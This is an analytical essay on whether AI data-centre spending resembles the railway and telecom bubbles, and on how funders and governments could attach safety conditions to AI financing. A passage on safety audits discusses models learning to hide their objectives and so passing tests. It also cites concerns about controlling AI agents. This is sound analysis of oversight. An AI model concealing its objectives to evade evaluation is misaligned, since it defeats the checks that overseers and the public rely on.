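Odlyzko estimated that companies had spent $150 billion on unnecessary networks in America and $50 billion elsewhere, according to *The Economist*, as cited by TaoSecurity. He later put the cost of the new long-distance American networks at around $100 billion, so these are rough figures.

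If traffic doubled every year, the share of fibre in use would rise from 2.7 percent to 100 percent in a little over five years. At 40 percent growth a year, the low estimate that WorldCom's Vint Cerf gave for 2003, it would take almost eleven. But better equipment let each strand carry far more data, so some strands stayed unused much longer. Others were sold cheaply. Google was buying unused fibre by the mid-2000s, when most of the people who had paid for the cables had already lost their money. The low price of moving data helped make online video affordable.

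### Explanations for why bubbles might be useful

The economist Carlota Perez argued in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) that booms like those in railways and telecoms are a normal stage in the spread of a major technology. In the first period, which she calls installation, financiers pay for more infrastructure than customers need. A crash follows, governments reform the rules, and other companies use the cheap infrastructure in a longer period she calls deployment.

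American fibre fits this pattern well, but British railways fit it less closely because Britain had booms in the 1830s, 1840s and 1860s, and investors earned good returns from the first. Continental Europe also built railways without relying on a mania, so a technology can be built out without a bubble.

In a 2006 paper on the Nasdaq, the American stock exchange that lists many technology companies, Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi showed that uncertainty about growth can make a share more valuable, so high prices need not mean that investors made a mistake. Suppose a share pays $1 a year and investors want a return of 10 percent. If they are sure the payment will grow by 4 percent a year, the share is worth about $17. If growth is equally likely to be zero or 8 percent, it still averages 4 percent, but the share is worth $30, the average of $10 at zero growth and $50 at 8 percent. If growth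 then turns out to be zero, the price drops from $30 to $10, even though $30 was a reasonable price given what investors knew.

"Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices" (2009) argues that a technology becomes riskier for investors as it spreads. While it is small, its failure would hurt few people. Once the whole economy depends on it, investors can no longer avoid the risk and want a higher return, so share prices fall even as the technology succeeds.

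Railway prices give limited support to the idea that shares fell because investors began to demand much higher returns everywhere. If they had, other shares should have fallen sharply too. In Campbell's data, established railways lost 57 percent between August 1845 and the end of 1850, while large companies in other industries lost about 3 percent. The telecom boom is also hard to explain by genuine uncertainty about traffic, since Coffman and Odlyzko had published how fast traffic was growing.

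Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber make a more positive case for bubbles in *Boom* (2024). Some technologies need many people to invest in different parts at once. Nobody wants to design an AI chip if there will be no data centres to put it in, or to build the data centres if there will be no chips. A shared and perhaps exaggerated belief in the future can persuade everyone to start together. Hobart and Huber think this is why some bubbles produce things that careful investors would never have funded.

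That argument works best when people build parts that fit together. During the telecom boom, shared conviction led companies to lay cable after cable between the same cities. Writing about the 1830s, the *Edinburgh Review* complained that two, three or four rival railway companies were starting at the same time between the same places. AI investment includes both complementary and duplicated work, because chips, power stations and data centres need one another, while several laboratories train very similar models.

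Harford describes another reason society might gain when investors lose. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American companies kept only 3.7 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Customers and everybody else got the rest. If companies keep so little, cautious investors will fund too few innovations, and overconfidence could partly make up for that.

### Why surviving railways are weak evidence for bubbles

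In 2000 and 2001, during the same optimistic boom that funded fibre networks, telecom companies spent about 100 billion euros on European licences for third-generation mobile phones. The money went to governments for permission to use radio frequencies and built nothing. People who praise bubbles rarely mention these auctions and usually cite railways and fibre, which turned out to be useful. Odlyzko reports that it is debatable whether the British railway boom of the 1860s did the public enough good to outweigh investors' losses.

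Counting only the booms that ended in a crash overstates how often booms end that way. *Bubble Investing*, a study of stock markets around the world since the start of the 20th century, found that markets that doubled in value later lost those gains only about 10 percent of the time. AI's resemblance to the railway and telecom booms is therefore weak evidence that it will end as they did.

Even for railways, the mania's effect is the difference between what Britain built and what it would have built without it. Lines between the big cities had already made money in the 1830s, so more would surely have followed anyway. The mania probably led to the network being built some years earlier, and to extra lines that nobody would otherwise have built, many of which did badly.

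### AI next to the earlier booms

The table uses peak or latest figures, and the measures differ enough that only large gaps between the figures are meaningful. The telecom investment figure covers the whole American industry, including spending unrelated to the internet.

| | British railways, 1840s | US telecoms, 1996–2002 | AI data centres, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment against GDP | About 7 percent in 1847 | About 1 percent in 2000 | About 2.5 percent of US GDP for five hyperscalers, some of it spent abroad |
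| Share of debt | Small at first. Most of the money came from shares, paid in instalments | Large, especially at new carriers | Hyperscalers' bond sales equal roughly a third of their capex. Developers borrow much more |
| Life of the asset | Many decades | Decades for fibre, several years for the equipment at each end | About three to seven years for chips, decades for buildings |
| Utilisation | Revenue per mile fell 27 percent from 1845 to 1848 | 2.7 percent of fibre in use in 2002 | Chips are scarce, but nobody publishes a reliable figure for the whole industry |
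| Main funders | Individuals, above all merchants and landed gentlemen | Shareholders, bondholders, banks and equipment suppliers | Hyperscalers, bond buyers, private credit, sovereign funds and chip suppliers |
| Speed of collapse | Shares fell 66 percent in under five years | Most of the damage came within about two years | No collapse by early December 2026 |

The Federal Reserve also compares AI with the telecom boom in its November 2026 report. According to 樊, the Fed judges that AI investment may soon grow faster than telecom investment did in the 1990s, and that the hyperscalers' strong cash flow has so far reduced their need to borrow. The table's figures already put AI well ahead, so the Fed probably defines AI spending more narrowly or telecom spending more broadly.

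The mix of funders affects how quickly a loss of confidence would slow construction. Railway shareholders had committed to pay future instalments, so money kept arriving for years after share prices fell. A telecom carrier that had to sell new bonds to keep building could run out of money within months. Hyperscalers are more like the railways, because they have their own income and have already signed their contracts, while neoclouds and AI laboratories are more like the telecom carriers.

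### Chips age faster than track or fibre

The political economist Brian Judge writes in *Brian Judge homes in on the growing mismatch* that chips make up about half the cost of an AI data centre and are effectively unusable after three to five years. He concludes that the AI boom, unlike the earlier ones, will not leave durable assets behind. Other estimates of chip life go up to seven years, but this does not change the comparison much. If demand arrives five years late, fibre that lasts 25 years has lost a fifth of its useful life, while chips may have lost most or all of theirs.

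An AI crash would leave some durable assets behind, although Judge says it would not. Buildings, cooling and power make up almost a third of Van Nieuwerburgh's cost estimate, and much of this infrastructure should last for decades. Trained models and better algorithms would also remain, and a bankrupt laboratory's methods might be worth more to its successors than its chips.

Short-lived chips would also shorten a glut. Suppose an industry has 50 percent more capacity than customers want, demand stays flat, nobody adds more, and the equipment wears out evenly. The excess disappears in a little over two years if the equipment lasts seven years, and in more than eight if it lasts 25. Dreazen reported in 2002 that so much fibre lay unused that new fibre companies would find it almost impossible to raise money. A crash in AI could hurt lenders as much as the telecoms crash did and still stop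 construction for a much shorter time.

### Whether AI could raise its own returns

Odlyzko's strongest evidence against the railway investors was that their plans needed more than a tenth of Britain's national income. Judge cites an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that AI companies will need about $2 trillion of new yearly revenue by 2030 to pay for the computing power they expect to use. That is around 2 percent of the world's output today. It is a vast amount compared with Anthropic's yearly revenue, which was rumoured to be about $60 billion when Judge wrote, but it is not impossible in the way the railway plans were.

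The limit might also move. Unlike a railway, AI could do research that improves the next generation of AI. It could also do paid work that makes the whole economy grow faster, giving customers more to spend on AI. Investors who expect this have a reason to dismiss forecasts based on today's sales, because the investment would help create the demand.

Railways increased Britain's need for horses to carry people and goods to and from stations, although both supporters and opponents had expected trains to reduce it. Investors in the 1840s still overestimated how fast such changes in demand would come. They talked about "railway speed" much as people in the 1990s talked about "internet time", and in both cases customers changed their habits more slowly than investors had hoped.

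AI that improves itself might not make its owners rich either. Suppose a new algorithm lets the chips in a data centre do twice as much work. If competition cuts the price of that work by 40 percent, the owner's revenue rises by a fifth. If the price falls by 60 percent, revenue falls by a fifth, even though customers get twice as much work. Nordhaus's estimate of 3.7 percent suggests that customers usually get most of the benefit.

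Odlyzko doubts that we can learn much about AI from railways. People in the 1840s understood what a railway was for, he told Harford, whereas with generative AI "we are losing contact with reality". Nobody can forecast the demand for superintelligence by counting carts on a road, so very high forecasts are as hard to refute as to support. Lenders still want their money back on a fixed date. A railway shareholder who held on long enough still owned a railway when the passengers came. But someone who buys chips in 2026 expecting AI to soon raise its own returns has to be right about the date to within a few years.

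## What investors and lenders can require on safety

Funders routinely attach conditions to their money, mostly to make sure they get it back. People who want AI developed more safely could try to add safety conditions to the same contracts. SoftBank's 2025 investment in OpenAI shows that a funder can help change how a frontier laboratory is organised.

### SoftBank's condition on OpenAI

At the start of 2025, a non-profit controlled OpenAI's business, and OpenAI capped the profits investors could earn from it. In its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), SoftBank promised $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion more in December, with co-investors supplying up to $10 billion of the total. The second payment would fall to $10 billion unless OpenAI changed its "economic waterfall", the rules for dividing its profits, by the end of the year or, in some circumstances,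 early 2026.

Missing the restructuring deadline would have cost OpenAI $20 billion, half of the total investment, although Fortune (2025) reported that the company could have looked for other investors to fill the gap. OpenAI finished restructuring in October, and SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) dates SoftBank's final payment to 26 December.

SoftBank's aim was commercial. It wanted a restructuring that would let OpenAI eventually list its shares, according to a Verdict report citing The Information. The published condition doesn't mention safety, although SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, later warned that superintelligence could be dangerous in the wrong hands.

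OpenAI was already planning to restructure, and investors in its October 2024 round had negotiated the right to get their money back if that took more than two years, so SoftBank probably contributed a deadline more than the idea. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control of the business after all. SoftBank still paid, because its condition was about profits, not control. State attorneys general, rather than SoftBank, negotiated terms on safety.

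A funder who cared about safety could copy the design of SoftBank's deal with OpenAI. SoftBank made funding that OpenAI badly wanted depend on a condition that both sides could easily check.

### Who can apply pressure, and when

| Tool | Who holds it | When they can use it | What a breach or refusal costs the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on a funding round | A large investor in a laboratory | Before paying | The unpaid money |
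| Board seat | Whoever the company's charter or an investment contract names | At board meetings, while the right lasts | Nothing automatic, but a majority of directors can replace the chief executive |
| Shareholder vote | Owners of voting shares | Usually once a year | Often only embarrassment, because most proposals are advisory |
| Loan covenant | Lenders | At each payment or reporting date until the company repays | Anything from a higher interest rate to early repayment |
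| Insurance terms | Insurers, and lenders that insist on cover | At renewal, or when the company makes a claim | A rejected claim, or the loss of cover that a loan requires |
| Refusal to invest | Any capital provider | When the company needs new money | The extra cost of other money, and any projects it can't fund |

The reported terms of the Hyperion notes, the CleanSpark bonds and Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio cover rent, power and repayment, not how safely anyone develops AI. Most loan contracts are private, so some may contain safety conditions that outsiders don't know about.

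### Board seats

One funder bought a role in OpenAI's safety decisions when the laboratory was still small. In 2017 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined the board. Open Philanthropy said its main reason for the partnership was the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. SoftBank's $30 billion was a thousand times as much, so a charity could hardly repeat the deal with a leading laboratory now.

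A board seat also gives less power than it may seem to if directors can't withstand pressure from the people who supply the money. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within four days, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns. The investors could not appoint OpenAI's directors, but most of the directors who had voted against Altman lost their seats.

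### What Anthropic's listing gave its investors

Anthropic went much further than most companies to protect itself from that kind of pressure. It sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, for about $94 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Seven chip and cloud companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion after costs.

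Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus, describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary investors | One per share, together 49.9 percent of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
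| F | The seven co-founders, through a jointly owned company | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Amazon and Google own 14.6 and 13.4 percent of Anthropic, but neither has a general vote. The trust elects four of the seven directors. The founders hold a majority of the general vote, which elects the other three, so they can fill those seats whatever other shareholders want. Selling more Class A shares doesn't weaken that majority. Public investors would normally decide a general vote only if most of the founders still at the company can't agree how to vote. The founders' votes then generally follow the split among Class A shareholders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI,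 2026).

Investors had more formal power before the listing. One of the seven directors represented holders of voting preferred shares, the kind that investors in private funding rounds usually buy. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), earlier versions of the charter also required either that director or 61 percent of the board to approve certain decisions. The listing raised far more than any private round, and investors gave up their reserved seat.

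### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic intends the trust's members to have no financial interest in the company. The trust has places for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trust has no authority over strategy or daily management, so it would have to act on safety mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. Stokel-Walker could not tell from the prospectus who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model.

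Outsiders have struggled to establish the limits of the trust's power. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), which describes the trust's design, mentions a stockholder supermajority that grows over time as the technology becomes more powerful. Shortly before Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, still described the trust's rules as undisclosed. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. The trust's chair comes from global health, and *Who controls powerful AI?* (KSL) names a drug company's chief executive and a former White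 House official as the members of the board's safety and risk committee.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against the interests of the people the company's conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Delaware law also lets shareholders of a listed benefit corporation sue directors who fail to do this, if together they own at least $2 million of its stock. At the offer price, that is about 24,000 Anthropic shares, which many small funds could afford. The suit would be hard to win, because the law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person could have made.

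The prospectus leaves Anthropic free to decide how much to spend on safety. Anthropic plans to use the money from the listing for general corporate purposes, including computing. It has $70.7 billion in contract payments due in the 12 months after September 2026, probably nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company but won't slow development unless the whole industry does. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports a warning in the prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning gives investors no right to demand precautions, and if anything it protects Anthropic from a later claim that it hid the danger.

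Taking power away from shareholders could still make Anthropic safer, as long as the founders and trustees are more careful than the shareholders would be. The fall in SoftBank's shares after Altman delayed OpenAI's listing suggests that some investors dislike caution when it costs them money. If the founders and trustees become less careful, a worried shareholder can do little except sell.

### Shareholder resolutions at the technology giants

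A US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule lets fairly small shareholders put proposals to a vote at listed companies, and several of these proposals have been about AI.

| Company and year | What the proposal asked for | Support | Can founders block it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix, 2024 | A report on its use of AI and ethical guidelines | About 43 percent | No |
| Apple, 2024 | A report on its use of AI and ethical guidelines | About 38 percent | No |
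| Microsoft, 2025 | A report on whether customers misuse its AI and cloud services to violate human rights | Over 26 percent | No |
| Alphabet, 2024 | A report on the risk of AI misinformation | About 18 percent | Yes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half the votes |
| Meta, 2024 | A report on the risk of AI misinformation | About 17 percent | Yes. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61 percent |

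None of these proposals asked a company to slow down or to guard against losing control of its AI, so the results are weak evidence of how shareholders would vote on one that did. They do show how much founders' control affects the outcome. If Zuckerberg voted against the Meta proposal, its 17 percent support came entirely from the 39 percent of votes he doesn't control. That means more than four in ten of those votes supported it, similar to the result at Netflix.

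Microsoft's shareholders will vote on the human rights proposal again on 8 December 2026. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) asks them to support it and says that its filers own more than $300 million of Microsoft's shares, almost four times as much as in 2025. One co-filer adds that 56 percent of non-insider investors in Palantir, which sells data software to armies and governments, backed a similar proposal there.

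In 2023 Norway's fund publicly asked boards to understand and take responsibility for their companies' use of AI, to be open about it, and to manage the risks. It supported the Apple proposal the following year. But it typically owns only one or two percent of a large company, so it needs many other shareholders to agree.

Shareholder proposals may soon become harder to file. Mr. CorpGov (2026) notes in *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* that the SEC has proposed scrapping the rule that gives shareholders the right to submit them. Holloway (2026) reports in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* that Microsoft has agreed to keep accepting proposals through 2027, whatever the SEC decides.

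Large shareholders often achieve more in private. In "Active Ownership" (2015), Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li studied 2,152 attempts by one big asset manager to change the environmental, social or governance practices of 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009. About 18 percent succeeded. After a successful attempt, the company's shares returned an average of 7.1 percent more than expected over the next year, while failed attempts made no difference to returns.

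Investors' requests were more likely to succeed at companies that worried about their reputation and, on environmental and social issues, when several investors worked together. A laboratory that advertises its concern for safety might therefore be a good target. But the high returns suggest that many successful requests were also good for profits, or that companies agreed when business was going well. Investors would find it much harder to persuade a laboratory to delay a valuable model.

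### What happens when investors refuse

Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen, in "The Impact of Impact Investing", asked how much a boycott raises a company's cost of capital, the return it has to offer investors. When some investors refuse to own a share, others have to own more of it than they would like, and they want a higher return for the extra risk. If the boycotted shares are about as volatile as the whole market, a simplified version of the calculation is

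extra return = market risk premium × s × (1 − ρ²) × b / (1 − b)

where the market risk premium is the extra return investors expect from shares over safe bonds, s is the boycotted companies' share of the stock market, ρ is the correlation of their returns with those of other companies, and b is the fraction of investors' wealth that joins the boycott.

Suppose the market risk premium is 5 percent, AI companies make up 30 percent of the market, and the correlation between AI shares and the rest of the market is 0.8. If investors with 5 percent of all wealth refuse to own AI shares, the companies' cost of capital rises by about 0.03 percentage points. For a $41 billion campus funded entirely by shareholders, that is about $12 million a year, a trivial amount. The increase is 0.14 points if those investors hold 20 percent of wealth and 0.54 points if they hold half.

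Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that existing ethical divestment changes the cost of capital by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Ethical investors would need to hold more than 80 percent of all investable wealth to raise that cost by a full percentage point. They conclude that people who want to change a company should buy its shares and vote. Voting works less well at Anthropic or Meta, where the founders can outvote other shareholders.

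Even Norway has found it difficult to refuse investments on ethical grounds. In November 2025 its parliament paused ethical exclusions from the country's sovereign wealth fund while the government reviewed the rules, partly because ministers feared the fund might have to sell its shares in large American technology companies.

Lenders may be harder to replace than shareholders. Daniel Green and Boris Vallee compared coal companies whose usual banks had adopted strict policies restricting coal lending with coal companies whose banks had not. The first group borrowed less, and other lenders did not fully make up the difference. These companies were also more likely to close coal-fired power plants. A bank that has lent to a company for years knows things about it that a new lender would have to learn, and few new lenders wanted to enter the coal industry.

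AI borrowers have more alternatives than the coal companies, since bond buyers and private-credit funds are still increasing their lending. Developers with weak credit resemble the coal companies most. Some banks were already reluctant to lend in the autumn of 2026, so a group of willing banks could probably have obtained an extra condition from such a developer, whereas Amazon could have sold a bond to other investors.

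### Why insurance gives little leverage

Insurers can demand precautions before they cover a risk, as when they make factories install sprinklers. They have good reason to do this for AI accidents of ordinary size. For a catastrophe, an insurer's own possible loss is too small to give it enough reason. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophe may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate".

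Suppose a laboratory has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion of damage, and its insurance policy pays at most $2 billion. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payment is only $2 million. A premium based on that payment gives the laboratory almost no reason to reduce the risk, and the insurer would not pay for an expensive inspection to prevent the damage.

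An insurer can also exclude AI from its policies. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators to let them do so. If a laboratory's lenders insist on insurance that covers AI, an exclusion could stop a loan. If they don't, the laboratory bears more of the risk itself.

### A loan covenant that lenders could check

Lenders on construction projects often have an independent engineer confirm that the work is on schedule before each payment. AI companies have accepted similar arrangements. Zinner reports that AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as the company's use of AMD chips reached certain milestones. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any OpenAI announcement that it had built artificial general intelligence, because some of Microsoft's rights depended on it.

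A safety covenant could combine the engineer's certificate with the expert panel. For a $10 billion loan to a laboratory in five equal payments, it might read:

> Before the lenders make each payment, the borrower gives them a report, less than 90 days old, from an auditor they have chosen. The report states whether the borrower has (a) run the agreed tests on all its models above the agreed size, including those it uses only internally; (b) given the auditor the agreed access to staff, records and models; and (c) adopted every safeguard that the test results require under its safety policy as it stood on the day of signing. If the borrower has failed to do any of these, the lenders withhold further payments until it corrects the problem. If it has not done so within six months, the interest rate on money already lent rises by one percentage point.

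A laboratory that failed the audit before its third payment would immediately lose access to $2 billion, enough to rent a gigawatt of computing for about eight weeks at the price in OpenAI's contract with Oracle. After six months it would also owe an extra $40 million a year on the $4 billion it had already borrowed. The covenant doesn't demand early repayment because a laboratory that suddenly had to find $4 billion might rush out a product to raise the money, and because lenders would probably hesitate to enforce such a severe penalty.

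The wording prevents the laboratory from choosing a lenient auditor, keeping a dangerous model for internal use to avoid the tests, or weakening its safety policy after signing. The laboratory could still train several models just under the size limit, so the auditor would need the power to apply the terms to smaller models with similar abilities. It could also borrow all the money before training its riskiest model, after which the lenders could only raise the interest rate. Making the last instalment of the loan the largest would reduce this risk.

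A bigger weakness is that lenders may not enforce safety conditions, because they earn interest by lending and can agree to waive a breach. If safety audits cost $30 million a year, they would pay for themselves on a fully drawn $10 billion loan only if they cut the yearly chance of a total loss by at least 0.3 percentage points. A reduction that large is possible, because an AI accident could bankrupt a laboratory through lawsuits, but lenders would not count most of the harm to other people. Requiring lenders to publish every waiver would at least stop them from waiving breaches in secret.

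Safety tests are also much less reliable than an engineer's measurements. Suppose ten of every 100 models are dangerous, and the tests catch six of those ten but also fail 5 percent of the safe models. About 4.5 percent of the models that pass are then dangerous, less than half the original rate. If the models get better at hiding what they would do, and the tests catch only two of the ten, about 8.6 percent of the models that pass are dangerous, only slightly below the original 10 percent, and most of the models that fail are safe. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline" as they learn to conceal their objectives.

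The covenant therefore mainly covers things an auditor can verify, such as whether the laboratory ran the tests and adopted the safeguards. A laboratory could meet every term and still release a dangerous model, so the covenant would be most useful against carelessness and broken promises.

Safety terms would be much harder to use in data-centre loans, which make up most of the debt, because the borrower is usually a developer or a special-purpose vehicle that doesn't train any models. The developer would have to put the same terms in its lease, and a hyperscaler that rented the building would have to pass them on to the laboratory. A hyperscaler with other landlords to choose from could refuse.

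### When other money defeats a condition

A laboratory that dislikes a condition can look for money elsewhere. It should accept the condition if complying costs less than refusing, where

cost of refusing = extra cost of replacement money + profit lost on projects it can't fund + cost of any delay

Suppose an investor offers a laboratory $10 billion with a safety condition. If the laboratory refuses, other investors would supply $9 billion at one percentage point more a year, and the laboratory would lose the 20 percent a year it would have earned on the missing $1 billion. Refusing would then cost $90 million plus $200 million, or $290 million a year, assuming no delay. The laboratory should accept a condition that requires a $30 million audit, but not one that would cost it $600 million in delayed sales. If other investors would supply only $5 billion and charge two percentage points more,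 refusing would cost $1.1 billion a year, and the laboratory should accept both conditions.

SoftBank was close to the second case in 2025. It supplied $30 billion of an OpenAI round worth up to $40 billion, so without it the other investors would have had to put in four times as much. It had much less leverage a year later, when it promised the same amount towards OpenAI's $122 billion round, because the others could have replaced it by putting in a third more.

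A single buyer in the bond market usually has almost no power to require safety terms. CleanSpark's notes attracted about $10 billion of orders for $2.276 billion of debt, so the sale would have failed only if investors behind more than three-quarters of the orders had refused to buy. Inflated orders make the true figure lower, but investors would still have had to organise a very large boycott in the few days before the sale.

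Some bond sales depend on one buyer. PIMCO bought about two-thirds of the Hyperion notes, and Meta would have struggled to replace that money quickly on the same terms. Meta had already accepted a higher interest rate than it would have paid on ordinary bonds, so it might have tolerated a cheap audit. If the safety condition had been costly, Meta would probably have sold ordinary bonds instead.

Anthropic became much harder to influence after it listed. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand in October 2026, before the listing added about $117 billion. The total is about three and a half times the contract payments due in the year from September. Zinner puts Anthropic's total commitments at roughly $900 billion over a much longer period. It may well need outside money again, then, but it can now choose when to raise it.

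A condition on one laboratory can also move business to a less careful rival. Investors with stakes in several laboratories could avoid this by asking all of them for the same audit. MGX and Nvidia, which have both invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, could do this. But Nvidia is unlikely to set any condition that would reduce chip sales, and its new Anthropic shares carry no general vote.

Such investors would also have to consider competition law. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, claiming that the three asset managers had used their shares in rival coal companies to reduce coal production. The firms denied it. Requiring the same audit of every laboratory should be easier to defend than an agreement to build fewer data centres, since every laboratory could pass the audit and keep building.

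## What governments can do through the financing

Investors who want every laboratory to accept the same safety audit would have to agree among themselves, and competition law might make that difficult. A government can impose one rule on all laboratories. It also controls several things that builders want, such as export licences and tax relief. Some of these powers are better at slowing spending than at making AI safer.

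| Public power | How it could slow construction | How it could make AI safer |
|---|---|---|
| Bank capital rules | By making bank loans to AI projects dearer | Hardly at all, since capital protects a bank from losses, whatever the borrower builds |
| Disclosure rules | By showing investors risks for which they then charge more | By showing them test results and accidents, if the rules cover these |
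| Review of foreign investment | By blocking or delaying a deal | By keeping foreign owners away from models and technical secrets |
| Export licences | By withholding chips from projects abroad | By setting terms for whoever uses the chips |
| Tax relief | By withdrawing it | By granting it only to projects that pass an audit |
| Public guarantees and rescues | By refusing them | By attaching safety terms |

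### Bank capital rules

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders, who take losses before depositors do. Regulators set a minimum, as a percentage of the bank's loans weighted by risk. Shareholders want a higher return than depositors, so a higher minimum makes lending more expensive.

Suppose banks lend $40 billion for a one-gigawatt campus, their shareholders want a 12 percent annual return, and their other funding costs 5 percent. Each extra percentage point of the loan funded with shareholders' capital then adds 0.07 points to the cost of the loan, or $28 million a year, which is trivial for a campus that might earn $13 billion a year in rent. If a regulator treated AI loans as three times as risky, the banks' capital might rise from 13 to 39 percent of the loan, adding about 1.8 points, or $730 million a year. Private credit costs only 1.5 to 2 points more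 than a bank's construction loan, so many borrowers would switch to funds that bank capital rules don't cover.

The Bank of England is loosening its capital rules. Its November 2026 report, which warned about AI debt, said that regulators would consult on lowering capital requirements for major banks' domestic lending, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). Its benchmark for bank capital is now about 13 percent, down from 14 percent before December 2025. That month, it also warned about AI share prices while planning to lower capital requirements (BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*). It has kept a separate buffer, which banks can run down in a crisis, at 2 percent (Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026)).

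The lower requirements apply to lending in Britain, so they would do little for a campus in Texas. But HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026) calls for rules that "support, rather than unduly constrain" investment in Britain, and for a better understanding of AI's risks.

American supervision has loosened too. In August 2026, two of the main bank regulators told their examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wants regulators to drop recent limits on examiners' criticism of banks because she thinks the limits could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). Fed governor Michael Barr has warned that lower capital and lighter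 supervision could produce a credit "sugar high" (Campbell 2026, *Fed's Barr*).

### Tax relief

Since 2025, American companies have been able to deduct the full cost of new chips from their taxable profits in the first year, instead of over six tax years. This faster deduction is worth about $700 million for a one-gigawatt campus with $28 billion of computing equipment, or 2.6 percent of the equipment's price, assuming a 21 percent tax rate and an 8 percent discount rate. Withdrawing it would slow construction only slightly. The relief also favours profitable hyperscalers, because a loss-making laboratory has no taxable profits to deduct from.

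Most American states also exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. At a 6 percent rate, the exemption saves the same campus about $1.7 billion. Illinois has required data centres to be carbon neutral or meet a green building standard to qualify, so a state could probably require a safety audit of any frontier developer that uses the site. A developer that disliked the condition could build in another state, though it would need to find power there.

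### What the central banks have required so far

The Federal Reserve's annual stress test already covers the largest banks' AI exposures. Barr has asked banks to keep monitoring trading partners with large AI positions, EconoTimes reports. He is less worried about direct losses, because the debt behind the boom is still limited and the largest banks have plenty of capital. He worries more that hedge funds with large debts might have to sell assets quickly if AI shares fell. According to Lichtenberg, Fed staff have also begun modeling scenarios ranging from an AI growth boom to an AI disappointment.

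In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework that helps examiners assess how banks use AI in their ordinary business. It doesn't cover loans to the companies that build AI, though its title might suggest a broader scope. Harker (2026) noted in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that by September, federal guidance had stopped short of rules even on banks' own use of AI.

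The Bank of England has announced more tests than rules. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank's 2027 test of whether financial firms can keep services running will include a frontier AI scenario. In December 2026, authorities were to rehearse their response to several AI-related incidents at once. The Bank and two other regulators are also consulting on cybersecurity guidance that explains existing rules without adding new ones.

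None of these measures limits lending to AI projects or requires a borrower to develop AI safely. Financial regulators exist to prevent losses that could bring down the financial system, and a misaligned model matters to them only if it might cause such losses.

### Where financial stability and alignment meet

That overlap has started to appear. In its November report, the Bank of England said recent incidents had illustrated the "challenges in aligning and controlling both individual agents and multi-agent dynamics". Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human help. The Bank listed these challenges among the reasons cyber and operational failures are becoming a bigger threat to stability.

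British financial companies already use AI agents, mostly under supervision. In a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80 percent of respondents had agents that support human decisions, 46 percent had agents that can act within set limits, and 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Bank thinks agents still play a limited part in the most important financial functions, but it wants safeguards to grow as agents gain authority.

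AI agents can do things their owners never wanted, but they can also cause harm when every agent works as intended. Suppose a fifth of a bank's deposits belong to customers whose agents all react to the same bad news. Human customers might take ten days to move that money, withdrawing 2 percent of the bank's deposits a day. The agents could move it all in an afternoon, and solving alignment for each agent separately would not prevent this.

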